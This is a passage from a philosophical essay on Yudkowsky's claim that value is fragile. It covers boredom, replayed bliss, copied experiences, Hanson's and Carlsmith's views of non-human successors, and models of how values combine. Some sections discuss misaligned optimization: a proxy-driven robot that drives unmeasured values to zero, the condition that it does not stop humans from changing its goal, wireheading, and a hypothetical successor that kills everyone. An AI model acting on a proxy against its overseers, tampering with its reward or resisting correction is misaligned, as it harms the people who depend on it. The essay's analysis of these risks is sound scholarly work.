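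In two of the studies, O'Brien tested whether the reason was that familiarity is pleasant in itself or that people discover things they missed the first time, and found more support for discovery. People's predictions were further off for more complex material, and the amount of novelty they found on repeating it helped to explain the error. This fits Yudkowsky's account of fun as learning. It also partly answers the complaint that his account is untestable, because experimenters can measure how much new material people find instead of assuming it is there.

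People enjoyed the second visit largely because it wasn't a perfect repetition, whereas the mind without boredom would repeat its experience perfectly. The results therefore help a defender of the replay less than they first appear to. O'Brien doesn't present his work as a case against novelty either, and told The Citizen, in *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, that the novel option is better in many cases.

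His participants also remembered what they had done before. A mind reset to exactly the same state before each replay would not remember the earlier ones, so its millionth experience would feel no worse than its first. The same is true of a mind that remembers the earlier replays but can no longer be bored by them. The hedonist is therefore right that the replay need not become unpleasant, and the tedium Williams describes is a danger only for minds more like ours.

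### Boredom as a feeling and as a judgement

Williams's answer to people who would cure boredom with a drug was that boredom is something close to a perception that one's surroundings no longer offer much. Removing the feeling would not change the surroundings, so a person who is never bored may have stopped noticing how little is on offer.

Nick Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, about life after technology has solved every practical problem, makes a similar distinction. Boredom is a feeling that advanced technology could remove. Interestingness is a quality of the activity or the life itself, so a person could be fascinated by something that isn't interesting, as Peer is by his table legs. A small change to the brain would be enough for people who care only about avoiding boredom, but people who also care about interestingness would need something interesting to do.

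It is hard to say what makes anything interesting apart from the minds that take an interest in it. Learning is a natural candidate. But on a strict standard, where a life is only as interesting as its discoveries are deep, everyone's life has become much less interesting since early childhood. In their first two years, children discover that objects go on existing when out of sight and that other people have thoughts, and no adult learns anything as important as that. A looser standard, on which a good conversation or a new novel is interesting enough, is more plausible, but it makes it harder to say exactly why carving the next table leg falls short.

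According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss eternal perfect bliss by reflex. The reviewer treats it as the worst case, available to anyone who can't find anything else to do. Yudkowsky, by contrast, claims that a future of replayed bliss would be worth almost nothing. Someone can believe that interestingness matters a great deal and still think that bliss without it is very good.

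Readers of the review had the same disagreement about purpose. One said that feeling purposeless is only an emotional state, so engineers could design future minds to find purpose in everything they do. Another said such a mind would be Nietzsche's "last man", who becomes happy by suppressing whatever in himself might object. The first reader asked whether anyone would really refuse a life in which every experience was more deeply meaningful than anyone can now imagine. The second still wanted to do purposeful things, and thought that engineering away the lack of purpose was no substitute.

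*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each advance removes some of the difficulty that gives life its shape, and that removing more suffering leads to more long-term boredom. But it also imagines that technology may one day erase all pain, which would presumably include boredom, since boredom is unpleasant. The objection would then have to be that a life can be stagnant even if it never feels that way, which is a claim about interestingness.

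### How many people want a varied life?

Surveys give some evidence of how much people value variety compared with feeling good. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe the psychologically rich life, a kind of good life that they think earlier research neglected. It has a variety of interesting experiences that change how a person sees things, whereas a happy life has comfort and pleasure and a meaningful life has purpose. The experiences needn't be pleasant. Quartz's examples include studying abroad and reading *Ulysses*, but also illness and living through a war.

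Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one. The table gives the results reported in Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* and in Quartz.

| Life chosen | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7 to 69.9 per cent, depending on the country |
| Meaningful | 14.2 to 38.5 per cent, depending on the country |
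| Psychologically rich | Germany 16.8, Japan, Korea and India about 16 each, Singapore 6.7 per cent |

The happy life was the most common choice in every country. No more than about one person in six chose the rich life in any country, and Germany and Singapore had the highest and lowest shares.

The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how undoing it would have made their lives better. About 28 per cent of the Americans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. One of them regretted not going to a four-year college and missing some interesting experiences. Among the Koreans, 35 per cent said richer, 37.4 per cent more meaningful and 27.6 per cent happier, according to Scientific American. The share of people who favoured a psychologically richer life was therefore about twice as high when they were asked about regrets as when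 they had to choose a whole life.

The participants weren't choosing a replay, so the first result is weaker support for hedonism than a hedonist might think. An ordinary happy life includes friends, meals, holidays and a good deal of change, even if it is more settled than the alternative. A person may choose it because it already seems varied enough. Forcing people to pick one life shows which they rank highest, but someone who ranks variety third may still think a life without any would be terrible.

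The minority who choose the rich life pose a different problem for hedonism. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) studied which emotions best identify each kind of life, in two samples of 158 and 435 people. Happiness and satisfaction marked the happy life. In both studies, grief was among the emotions that marked the psychologically rich life, along with passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. People who would choose such a life seem willing to accept some pain for what comes with it. A hedonist has to say these people are making a mistake, unless the people expect the pleasures to outweigh the grief.

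Hedonists can say this without contradiction, because their theory is about what is good for people, not what they choose. A survey of people's choices therefore can't refute or prove it. Survey evidence could count more against Yudkowsky's position, because fun theory appeals to what people would want on reflection. The surveys suggest that people differ in how much novelty they want, but they don't come close to showing that most people would be content with the replay.

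O'Brien found that people expect repetition to be duller than it is. The hedonist can therefore make the subtler argument that some people who recoil from the imagined replay may partly be making the same mistake. But that mistake can't explain the dislike of a reader like the LessWrong commenter, who accepted that the thrill would be exactly the same and still preferred death.

### What an exact copy is worth

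The mind in *Value is Fragile* replays its experience everywhere it can reach as well as until the end of time, so its future contains an enormous number of exact copies. Suppose one such experience has value *v*. If every copy counts in full, *n* copies are worth *n* × *v*. But perhaps each copy is worth only half as much as the one before. Then the total is

*v* + *v*/2 + *v*/4 + … = 2*v* × (1 − 1/2ⁿ).

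Ten copies are worth 10*v* on the first rule and about 1.998*v* on the second, and the second total stays below 2*v* however many copies there are. On the second rule, a galaxy full of copies of one blissful moment would be worth less than two different moments of the same quality, which is about what Yudkowsky means by "almost nothing".

The total depends heavily on the choice of one half. If each copy were worth 99 per cent of the one before, the total would approach 100*v*. If the second copy were worth *v*/2, the third *v*/3 and so on, the total would grow without limit, though a million copies would still be worth only about 14*v*. It is much harder to say how much less the millionth copy adds than to feel that it adds less than the first.

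More radically, the copies might add nothing because there is only one experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains in exactly the same conscious state and asks whether they have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). He argues for Duplication.

Bostrom's main moral argument is about pain. Suppose someone is deciding whether to make an exact copy of a brain in agony. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. Torturing a person would also not make things worse if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Unification would then mean that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

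He also argues that if identical experiences merge into one, a measurement can stop being good evidence. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, a few unlucky observers in an infinite universe will still measure it as 3.1. People trust their reading of 2.7 because observers see the true value far more often than a false one. But if identical experiences merge, the many correct readings no longer count for more than the rare mistakes.

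Bostrom also thinks that Unification conflicts with common sense. If it were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some brain was in millions of years ago. Unification would apply to copies at different times as well as in different places, so if the perfect experience were replayed, only the first performance would count.

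Bostrom could find only one explicit supporter of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who used it to argue that there is only one person in all of conscious life. One participant in a 2008 mailing list discussion also sided with it. Another, who signed himself Bruno, called the argument from the infinite universe "wishful thinking". He thought ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are much rarer than others. The charge of wishful thinking has some force, since an unwelcome moral consequence doesn't show that a claim about consciousness is false. But Bostrom thinks the claim gets part of its meaning from what it implies for ethics and evidence, and without those implications it is hard to say what the two sides disagree about.

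Counting the copies may not be simple. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious mind by sliding a sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire and component, which leaves two computers running the same mind. He thinks the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half could then run differently from the other if someone changed its inputs. He argues that if the insulation is imperfect or covers only some of the parts, there can sometimes be a fractional number of identical experiences, in which case the *n* in the formula above might not be a whole number.

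Bostrom's view, Duplication, implies that a million copies of a blissful moment are a million experiences. A person could accept this and still say that the later ones add little value. But hardly anyone thinks that the thousandth identical moment of torture is less bad than the first, so someone who discounts repeated pleasure has to explain why pleasure is different. Discounting also runs into trouble if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many copies of every experience. A rule that halves the value of each new copy would then make everything anyone does worthless.

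A defender of novelty can avoid both problems by applying the discount within a life or a civilization instead of across every copy in the universe. A moment of bliss then keeps its full value as a feeling, but a life that contains only that moment lacks something else that makes lives good. One of Yudkowsky's commenters made a similar suggestion, that people assign value to a whole history, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, and not to each fruit separately. Torture can then be just as bad every time, because the discount doesn't change how much each feeling counts. But the defender can no longer conclude directly that the replay is worth almost nothing, since a galaxy of bliss keeps the value of all its pleasure.

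A hedonist who accepts Unification, on the other hand, has a reason to avoid the replay. If identical experiences count only once, making them different increases the total. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* used this reasoning against the society of identical people. The commenter said that on some theories of consciousness, two copies of a mind are morally no different from one, so a civilization with large but finite resources should create a fair amount of harmless variation. But differences as trivial as the colour of a few pixels would be enough.

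## The view that very different successors could be worth having

A hedonist can accept Yudkowsky's forecast of endless replay but deny that it would be a loss. People who hold the cosmopolitan view, that minds very unlike ours could make a future as worthwhile as ours, usually doubt the forecast itself. They imagine a galaxy of beings who share few human aims but still find plenty worth doing. One critic of the fragility argument gave the example of Martians, who would surely find worth in a Martian future.

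Yudkowsky once held something like this view. In *Value is Fragile* he recalls the science fiction he read as a child, in which narrow-minded villains enslave aliens for not looking human, or AIs on the assumption that silicon can't be conscious, and the heroes know better. History supports the moral of those stories. People have often limited their concern to their own tribe, race or sex, and later generations have thought them wrong. Someone who calls every nonhuman future worthless could be making the same mistake.

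### Hanson on heritage

Robin Hanson starts from how values are likely to change, whether or not anyone approves. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a December 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he argues that people today inherit layers of innovation built up over a long time in cells, in human minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced most of these innovations, and they carry values as well as beliefs. Newer layers grow faster than older ones, so people come to rely on the newer ones, as farmers stopped relying on hunting.

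Hanson thought that within a century human minds might move from brains to computers as "ems", software copies of particular people's brains. Later, engineers could make AIs by transferring the contents of minds into new designs. Values would keep changing throughout. On this view, people today mostly owe it to the future to avoid disasters that would destroy what has accumulated.

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post by Hanson, gives three reasons to expect large changes even without AI. Anthropologists have found that culture can make humans very different from one another. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive now might therefore live alongside more powerful descendants with very different values. Hanson (2012) had already predicted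 more conflict between overlapping generations as change speeds up, in a comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”.

People disagree about how far human values can drift. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz retells a conversation in which Katja suggested to Hanson that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as experiencing happiness, stays much the same. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. His example shows that priorities change, but not that values can drift to any degree, because a culture can rank honour above happiness while its members still enjoy their meals and get tired of sitting still.

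Hanson also suspects that people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had understood them. If those changes were good on the whole, progress depended partly on people's ignorance of what was coming. This is a serious reason not to let people today veto future changes. However, every generation judges the past by the values it ended up with, and a civilization of paperclip maximizers would also see its history as progress. People's approval today of the drift since 1500 therefore doesn't show whether they have reason to welcome further drift.

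In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will literally be our descendants. He counts as "genes" whatever parts of people shape their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been cultural. People are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, art, inquiry and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. He compares people who fear such descendants to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day dominate, even though there are no space people yet to defend against.

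Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even if those descendants are very strange. This is a weak reason to value them, because people have no obligation to want what natural selection favours. His list of inherited traits is more reassuring, but Yudkowsky would also welcome machines that kept laughter, friendship and inquiry. Like Moravec, Hanson relies here on values being passed on, while the fragility argument is about what happens if they aren't.

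*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* compares Hanson's and Yudkowsky's preferences and finds that Yudkowsky's are harder to satisfy, but that this doesn't make them wrong. Its author thinks people overstate how many of their goals are terminal. If a wish about descendants is only a means to something else, the author would rather move it towards Hanson's position, for instance by accepting software copies of people that preserve their identity imperfectly. This is sensible advice, but anyone following it still has to identify what the wish was a means to.

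### What the imagined galaxy already contains

Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on this in 2008, asking what good he expected the future to contain "even if almost no one values this good in itself". If the answer was nothing, Yudkowsky said, Hanson had described a universe empty of value. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. When Yudkowsky asked for an example of a change in values, Hanson suggested ems who would be only mildly upset at dying while other recent copies of them lived on, which didn't seem terrible to him.

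Ems are a mild example, because they would still have human minds, with human pleasures and boredom. A person could accept them and still reject many other changes. Hanson might have answered instead that some goods are useful enough to appear even if nobody values them for themselves. If capable minds must keep exploring to compete, for example, they will produce some variety even if they don't value it, though it is harder to see why they would have to enjoy it.

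*Value is Fragile* replies that people who picture a strange and wonderful civilization tend to include consciousness, enjoyment, variety and learning without noticing, because these seem too basic to be human peculiarities. Yudkowsky says that trying to be cosmopolitan removes only a surface layer of obviously human goals. People still imagine the deeper ones, but an arbitrary goal need not include any of them.

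He also answers the argument from the history of moral progress. People abandon an old rule, he argues, "at the behest of some higher rule". Those who stopped ignoring the suffering of foreigners, for example, already thought suffering mattered and came to see that it mattered just as much abroad. A paperclip maximizer has no such standard to extend. Even among humans, only some wish to embrace many kinds of mind, so somebody will have to work to bring about a universe that satisfies that wish.

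This is a good reply to people who would leave the future unguided and expect it to be interesting. It has less force against a cosmopolitan who admits to having standards but says they are few and loose. Such a person might want successors to be conscious, enjoy their lives and keep discovering things, but not mind if they lost everything else on Frankena's list. The disagreement would then be about how much successors need to share with us.

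### Sympathy, boredom and consciousness

Yudkowsky had offered his own short list of human qualities eleven days earlier, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top. He thought that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. If an alien species had independently evolved just these few things, he wrote, "we might even want to be friends". He also called making such a list a fool's errand, since nobody knows how human values would change if a single emotion disappeared.

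He imagined four alien civilizations whose sense of boredom differs from ours, to show what boredom contributes. In the first, everyone plays the best level of the best video game ever discovered, forever. The second needs variety, but a slightly different shade of pixel is enough. The third has no fear of life becoming too simple and turns itself into orgasmium. The fourth gets bored more easily than humans do, so its people would seem chaotic to us, never playing a game long enough to get good at it.

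Yudkowsky thought that if an alien species had a sense of boredom close to ours, each civilization might find the other worth visiting. Humans would recognize the quality of the aliens' art, even though it would be unlike anything they had seen. He borrowed the novelist Orson Scott Card's words "ramen" for aliens we could get along with and "varelse" for aliens with whom there is no reason to try.

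The second civilization shows why it isn't enough for successors to value variety. Its people value variety and, by their own standards, never repeat themselves, but they differ from us in which experiences they count as the same. A machine that inherited a rule against repetition without the human sense of what counts as repetition could end up like them.

The fourth civilization is more awkward for Yudkowsky. Its people would find humans too dull to bother with, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that human history has been nearly worthless. A cosmopolitan can ask us to be just as cautious in judging the other civilizations, whose lives might be good for those who live them even if outsiders find them tedious. Yudkowsky can answer that he judges by human standards because he has no others. But he says only that the fourth civilization's needless chaos would lower its quality, so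 even by his standards, aliens can have the wrong amount of boredom and still have a future worth something.

The test also conflicts with the main claim of *Value is Fragile*, that a worthwhile future requires detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals. Aliens who evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness independently would have inherited nothing from us, yet we might want them as friends. Yudkowsky allows that evolved aliens might or might not acquire roughly our kind of boredom. His main claim is easier to defend if it covers only futures that begin with humans and the machines they build.

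### Minds that are not random draws

A goal chosen at random from all possible goals would probably have nothing to do with enjoyment or discovery. But the minds that people meet or build won't have goals chosen this way, because the process that produces them will make some goals more likely than others.

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, published soon after *Value is Fragile*, a human starship meets two alien species that are also products of evolution. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the height of goodness. The Super Happies have abolished pain and are appalled that humans let children suffer, much as the humans are appalled by the Babyeaters. The Super Happies propose changing all three species, including themselves, so that everyone can live together.

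The story shows that evolved minds could disagree deeply about right and wrong, but both alien species are conscious and care about things other than paperclips. Most readers would find the Babyeaters' future horrifying, and many would want to keep more of human life than the Super Happies allow, but neither future resembles the "moral noise" that Yudkowsky expects from arbitrary goals. The story suggests that Yudkowsky himself could imagine alien futures that were neither human nor empty, though fiction can't tell us what evolution produces elsewhere.

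Training on human writing is another process that favours some goals. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarizes the reply in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that even if you know a mind was produced by natural selection or training on data, you can infer little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. An AI might therefore learn to behave as people do in familiar situations and still want something quite different once it had the power to remake its surroundings.

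This premise applies to evolved minds as well as trained ones, so it covers humans living in conditions their ancestors never met. People in modern cities use contraception and eat sweets that do them no good, but most still want friends, children and new experiences. The origin of a mind can therefore tell us something about what it will want later. How much of human value current language models have acquired is an empirical question.

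*varieties of doom* cites evidence that different large models trained on the same world learn similar representations of it, which makes machine minds look less alien than Yudkowsky once expected. The author accepts that this doesn't settle what those minds want, because someone could still attach a stupid goal to a capable planner. A commenter thought one of the cited studies showed something more complicated than convergence.

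### Would machine successors want fun?

In his interview series *The Trajectory*, Daniel Faggella asks guests what would make a successor to humanity worthy. Hanson's episode is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive". That condition is about whether a civilization lasts, and a civilization could meet it without enjoying anything. According to *varieties of doom*, Yudkowsky told Faggella that a good future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun".

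The essay adopts Yudkowsky's standard and estimates whether AI successors would meet it. It uses the list at the end of *Value is Fragile* to decide what "fun" requires. The essay's author also looked at fun theory again and found less about the basic mechanics of fun than they remembered from reading it as a teenager.

| Condition | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| The successors are conscious | 80 per cent |
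| There are separate minds to care about | 90 per cent |
| They care about each other, if they want fun | 99 per cent |
| They get bored | 90 per cent |
| They avoid wireheading | 80 per cent |
| They go on learning | 90 per cent |

Multiplying these gives about 46 per cent, which the author lowers to one in three because the list is incomplete. The author gives a 50 per cent chance that successors would feel they were choosing freely, but leaves this out of the total because a good future might not need it.

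The estimate for boredom comes from a practical problem with language models. They predict each word from the words before it, so one repetition makes the next more likely, and a model can get stuck on a single word. Any working agent needs some way to break out of such loops. The author suggests that boredom does this over longer periods, or that it makes a mind explore when learning slows down, but concedes that people wouldn't value every version of boredom that might result. This concedes more than a 10 per cent chance of failure suggests, because changing the shade of a pixel would be enough to get past a mechanism that only prevents exact repetition.

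Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward. The author compares it to heroin, which most people could obtain but have learned to fear. An agent that cheats on small tasks will fail at long ones, so developers should have to deal with this before they can build generally capable agents. The author also points out that successful agents, including some that play *Minecraft*, already direct their own learning from one task to the next.

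The argument that successors would care about each other starts from video games, which people play for hours without expecting money or status. Machines that enjoyed similar things would want to enjoy them together, and would have to keep the games worth playing for everyone. They would therefore have a reason to treat good playmates well, but much less reason to care about anyone too ill or too slow to play. This falls well short of the sympathy in Yudkowsky's test.

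The multiplication also assumes that the conditions are independent, though the same training would influence all of them. If they depended on each other as closely as possible, the chance of meeting every condition would be 80 per cent, the lowest of the six estimates. The author says the numbers are rough and should be taken seriously but not literally.

A larger problem is how the essay estimates the chance of a future with nothing of value. It multiplies the chances that each of six conditions fails and gets about 4 in 10 million, which is the chance that all six fail together. Yudkowsky thinks losing one critical value can be enough. If all six are critical, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one fails, which is 54 per cent. The danger can therefore look negligible or more likely than not on the same estimates, depending on whether value is fragile.

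The essay's author also considers a humanlike successor that kills everyone and then colonizes the universe. The author calls deliberately causing this an atrocity, but values the resulting future at 70 per cent of what humans could have achieved. The author then compares two buttons. One carries a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 95 per cent of people and permanently ends industrial civilization, and the other carries a 10 per cent chance of humans being replaced by such a successor. The author would press the second button, but would switch to the first if the successor were a paperclip maximizer.

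With these numbers, though, the successor's worth doesn't change which button is better for the long-term future. If ending industrial civilization loses nearly everything, the first button loses about 15 per cent of the future's expected value, while the second loses 3 per cent with the humanlike successor and 10 per cent with a worthless one. The successor's worth matters more to how much risk someone should accept, since the second button would be better up to a 50 per cent chance of replacement by the humanlike successor, but only up to 15 per cent if the successor were worthless. This difference comes entirely from the 70 per cent figure, which the author assumes.

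### Distrust between humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in "An even deeper atheism" that the fragility argument may prove too much. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences inside experience machines. Yudkowsky thinks either future would be worth almost nothing. If these friends still held their views after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards paperclip maximizers.

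Two sets of values can agree in everyday life but diverge when someone pursues them with enormous power. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both will usually help a sick neighbour. But if they controlled a galaxy, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree about which pleasure was best, and each might think the others' choice wasted the galaxy.

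Yudkowsky might reply that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its strange goals, so it could end up with almost any goals after reflecting. Humans also start reflecting with different goals, though theirs are much more alike.

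Someone who followed this reasoning to the end would trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps not for long, because reading a book or falling in love could change their values slightly. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith accepts this conclusion, and Carlsmith thinks many humans would create something far better than paperclips. If he is right, value can survive differences as large as those between people, and perhaps some differences between people and machines.

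Carlsmith also observes that people have never needed identical values to live together, partly because nobody has had complete power over everyone else. He suggests treating the danger from AI partly as a balance-of-power problem. Values would still matter, since a world divided between machines that make staples and machines that make thumbtacks would hardly be better than one ruled by either kind alone. People who care about good things would still need enough power to protect them.

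A commenter on the essay compared new AIs to new people. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason. The commenter thought that adding 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability might also be harmless, unless they were warlike or united against humans. The comparison is less reassuring about whether the AIs would be worth having than about the power humans would lose to them. New people have human brains, so they will probably get bored and enjoy discovering things, but it is uncertain whether AIs would.

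When Hanson published *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, most people who responded said they worried more about AIs than about future humans, because future humans would still share far more of their values. Hanson complained that they could hardly explain why future humans would share more. One possible explanation is that children don't have to learn from their culture to dislike monotony. But this would no longer be a reason to trust future humans more if they could edit their brains and chose to remove boredom.

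## Whether one missing value lowers the total or wipes it out

People who edited boredom out of their brains could lose novelty but keep everything else on Frankena's list. How much value their future would lose depends on how values combine. Suppose value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and a future scores 0.9 on nine of them. The table shows the total under three rules for combining the scores as the tenth component, novelty, falls from 0.9 to 0.

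| Rule | Novelty 0.9 | Novelty 0.1 | Novelty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0 |

If values average, losing novelty costs a tenth of the total. If they multiply, or if the lowest score decides, it costs everything.

Yudkowsky's judgment about the mind without boredom requires something like taking the minimum or the product of the component values, but neither rule works for every value on the list. Both would make a future without humour worthless, but he says only that such a world would be sad. A civilization with no sense of beauty would be drab, but its members could still love each other and find things out. Consciousness is different, because jokes that nobody hears and friends who feel nothing seem to be worth nothing. A more plausible rule therefore averages most of the components and multiplies the result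 by a few essential ones.

It is less clear whether novelty belongs with humour or with consciousness. Let *A* be the average of the other components, *n* the score for novelty, and *c* the share of value that survives when novelty is gone. Then

V = *A* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *n*).

A hedonist who thinks the replay loses no value sets *c* at 1, while Yudkowsky sets it close to 0. Someone who sets it at 0.3 would value the future in the last column of the table at 0.27, which is a terrible loss but still leaves some value.

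People can test their own value of *c* by thinking about gambles. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to measure value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. A future is worth less than half if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Few people would toss that coin to avoid a future without jokes, but more might toss it to avoid the replay. If the replay is worth only 1 per cent of the best future, they should also accept a 98 per cent risk of extinction for a 2 per cent chance of the best future. Anyone who would toss the coin but hesitates at the second gamble thinks novelty matters a great deal, but not that everything depends on it.

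### Moore on wholes and parts

G. E. Moore doubted that anyone could find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he gave the example of someone admiring a beautiful object. The object has hardly any value if nobody sees it, and bare consciousness has little value, but the admiration has a great deal. A whole can also be worth less than its parts suggest. Pleasure may be good, but pleasure in another person's pain makes things worse. Moore called such wholes organic unities.

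Novelty seems to be valuable in combination with other things, such as understanding, friendship or adventure. Random static and the digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but nobody would want a galaxy full of either. Losing novelty could therefore lower the total value by far more than novelty would add on its own.

However, Moore held that a part keeps its own value whatever whole it belongs to. If a moment of bliss has value by itself, it has the same value inside the replay, and a bad arrangement would have to cancel the value of all those moments to reduce the total to zero. Moore offers no formula for calculating the value of a whole and instead asks people to consider each one and judge it. His principle therefore allows the collapse Yudkowsky describes but gives no reason to expect it.

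### When many values have to survive

Suppose value has 20 components, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of reaching a successor. If all 20 are essential, the chance that the successor keeps any value is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If value is instead a plain average of the components, the successor loses about 5 per cent of it on average, however many components there are.

These chances, like the estimates in *varieties of doom*, are probably not independent, because one process passes on many values at once. Suppose the process works well nine times in ten, when each component has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and badly one time in ten, when each has a 59 per cent chance. Each component still has a 95 per cent chance overall, but all 20 now survive about 74 per cent of the time.

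Dependence between failures can also raise the chance of losing a value. If no two failures ever occurred together, 20 risks of 5 per cent each would mean that exactly one value was always missing. Each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks just one value, but a process that reliably got 19 values right and one wrong would be strange.

Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of its scores on several factors. In their toy model, each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent of them is worth 0.48. The low average comes mostly from assuming that a civilization is as likely to do terribly on a factor as to do well. If each score instead fell between 0.8 and 1, the average future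 would be worth 0.59.

One defense of multiplying values together is a comparison with a person's wellbeing. Someone with good health, money and friends who suffers from severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the typical person's than to that of the luckiest people. This seems right, but a typical life is worth a lot, so the comparison supports the claim that one missing value causes a large loss, but not a total one.

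### What a strong optimizer does to the values it lacks

So far, we have assumed that novelty scores low. There is reason to expect this under a powerful optimizer, because any resources it uses for a value it doesn't have are unavailable for the values it does have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this effect mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are too limited to provide unlimited amounts of them all. The human gives a robot a goal, called a proxy, that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

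One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed a fixed limit.

In a smaller version with two attributes, revenue starts at 2 and diversity at 6. The total is 8, and the squares add up to 40, which is the limit. The robot maximizes only revenue. As it gives up diversity for revenue, the total at first rises, reaching 8.9 when both are about 4.5, so people who checked on it early would think it was working well. But the robot continues until revenue is 6.3 and diversity is 0, and the total falls to 6.3.

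Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute left out of its proxy ends up at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

This may not be a disaster, as the example shows. True value can fall without limit only if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the possible worlds that reach any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set. This tends to be true when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or is harder to achieve. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. The attributes don't have to be multiplied together, because even a plain sum can become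 very negative if one of its terms does.

The second condition makes it harder to use this result to support the argument about boredom. Community well-being can fall a long way, from thriving to miserable, but novelty can't fall below zero, the level of an exact replay. The theorem explains why a mind that doesn't value novelty might remove all of it, but whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how bad a total lack of novelty is. The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources, whereas a mind that wants to learn needs some novelty.

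Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the robot leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult without a complete list of them. The other is to let the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. If the robot never wastes resources, and the human always chooses the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use, each small step makes things better. In the two-attribute example, the human would start with revenue and intervene before diversity fell below 4.5.

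In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if the robot works slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from changing its goal. Yudkowsky's scenario has no people who could step in this way, because nobody who still wants the missing value has any power left.

### Goals that are nearly right

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that leave something out entirely. In 2026, the philosopher Neth pointed out that a goal could instead include every human value in simplified form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) took up this criticism and showed that such a goal can also fail, because it can trade values off at the wrong rate.

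*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant. Its goal is to serve more meals and to make its customers more satisfied. With a fixed budget, it has to choose between many cheap meals and fewer good ones. If its goal gives enough weight to quantity, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is part of the goal. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and the worst goal of this kind leads to the efficient outcome that people like least. A mind with a very weak taste for novelty could therefore end up with as little novelty as a mind with no taste for it.

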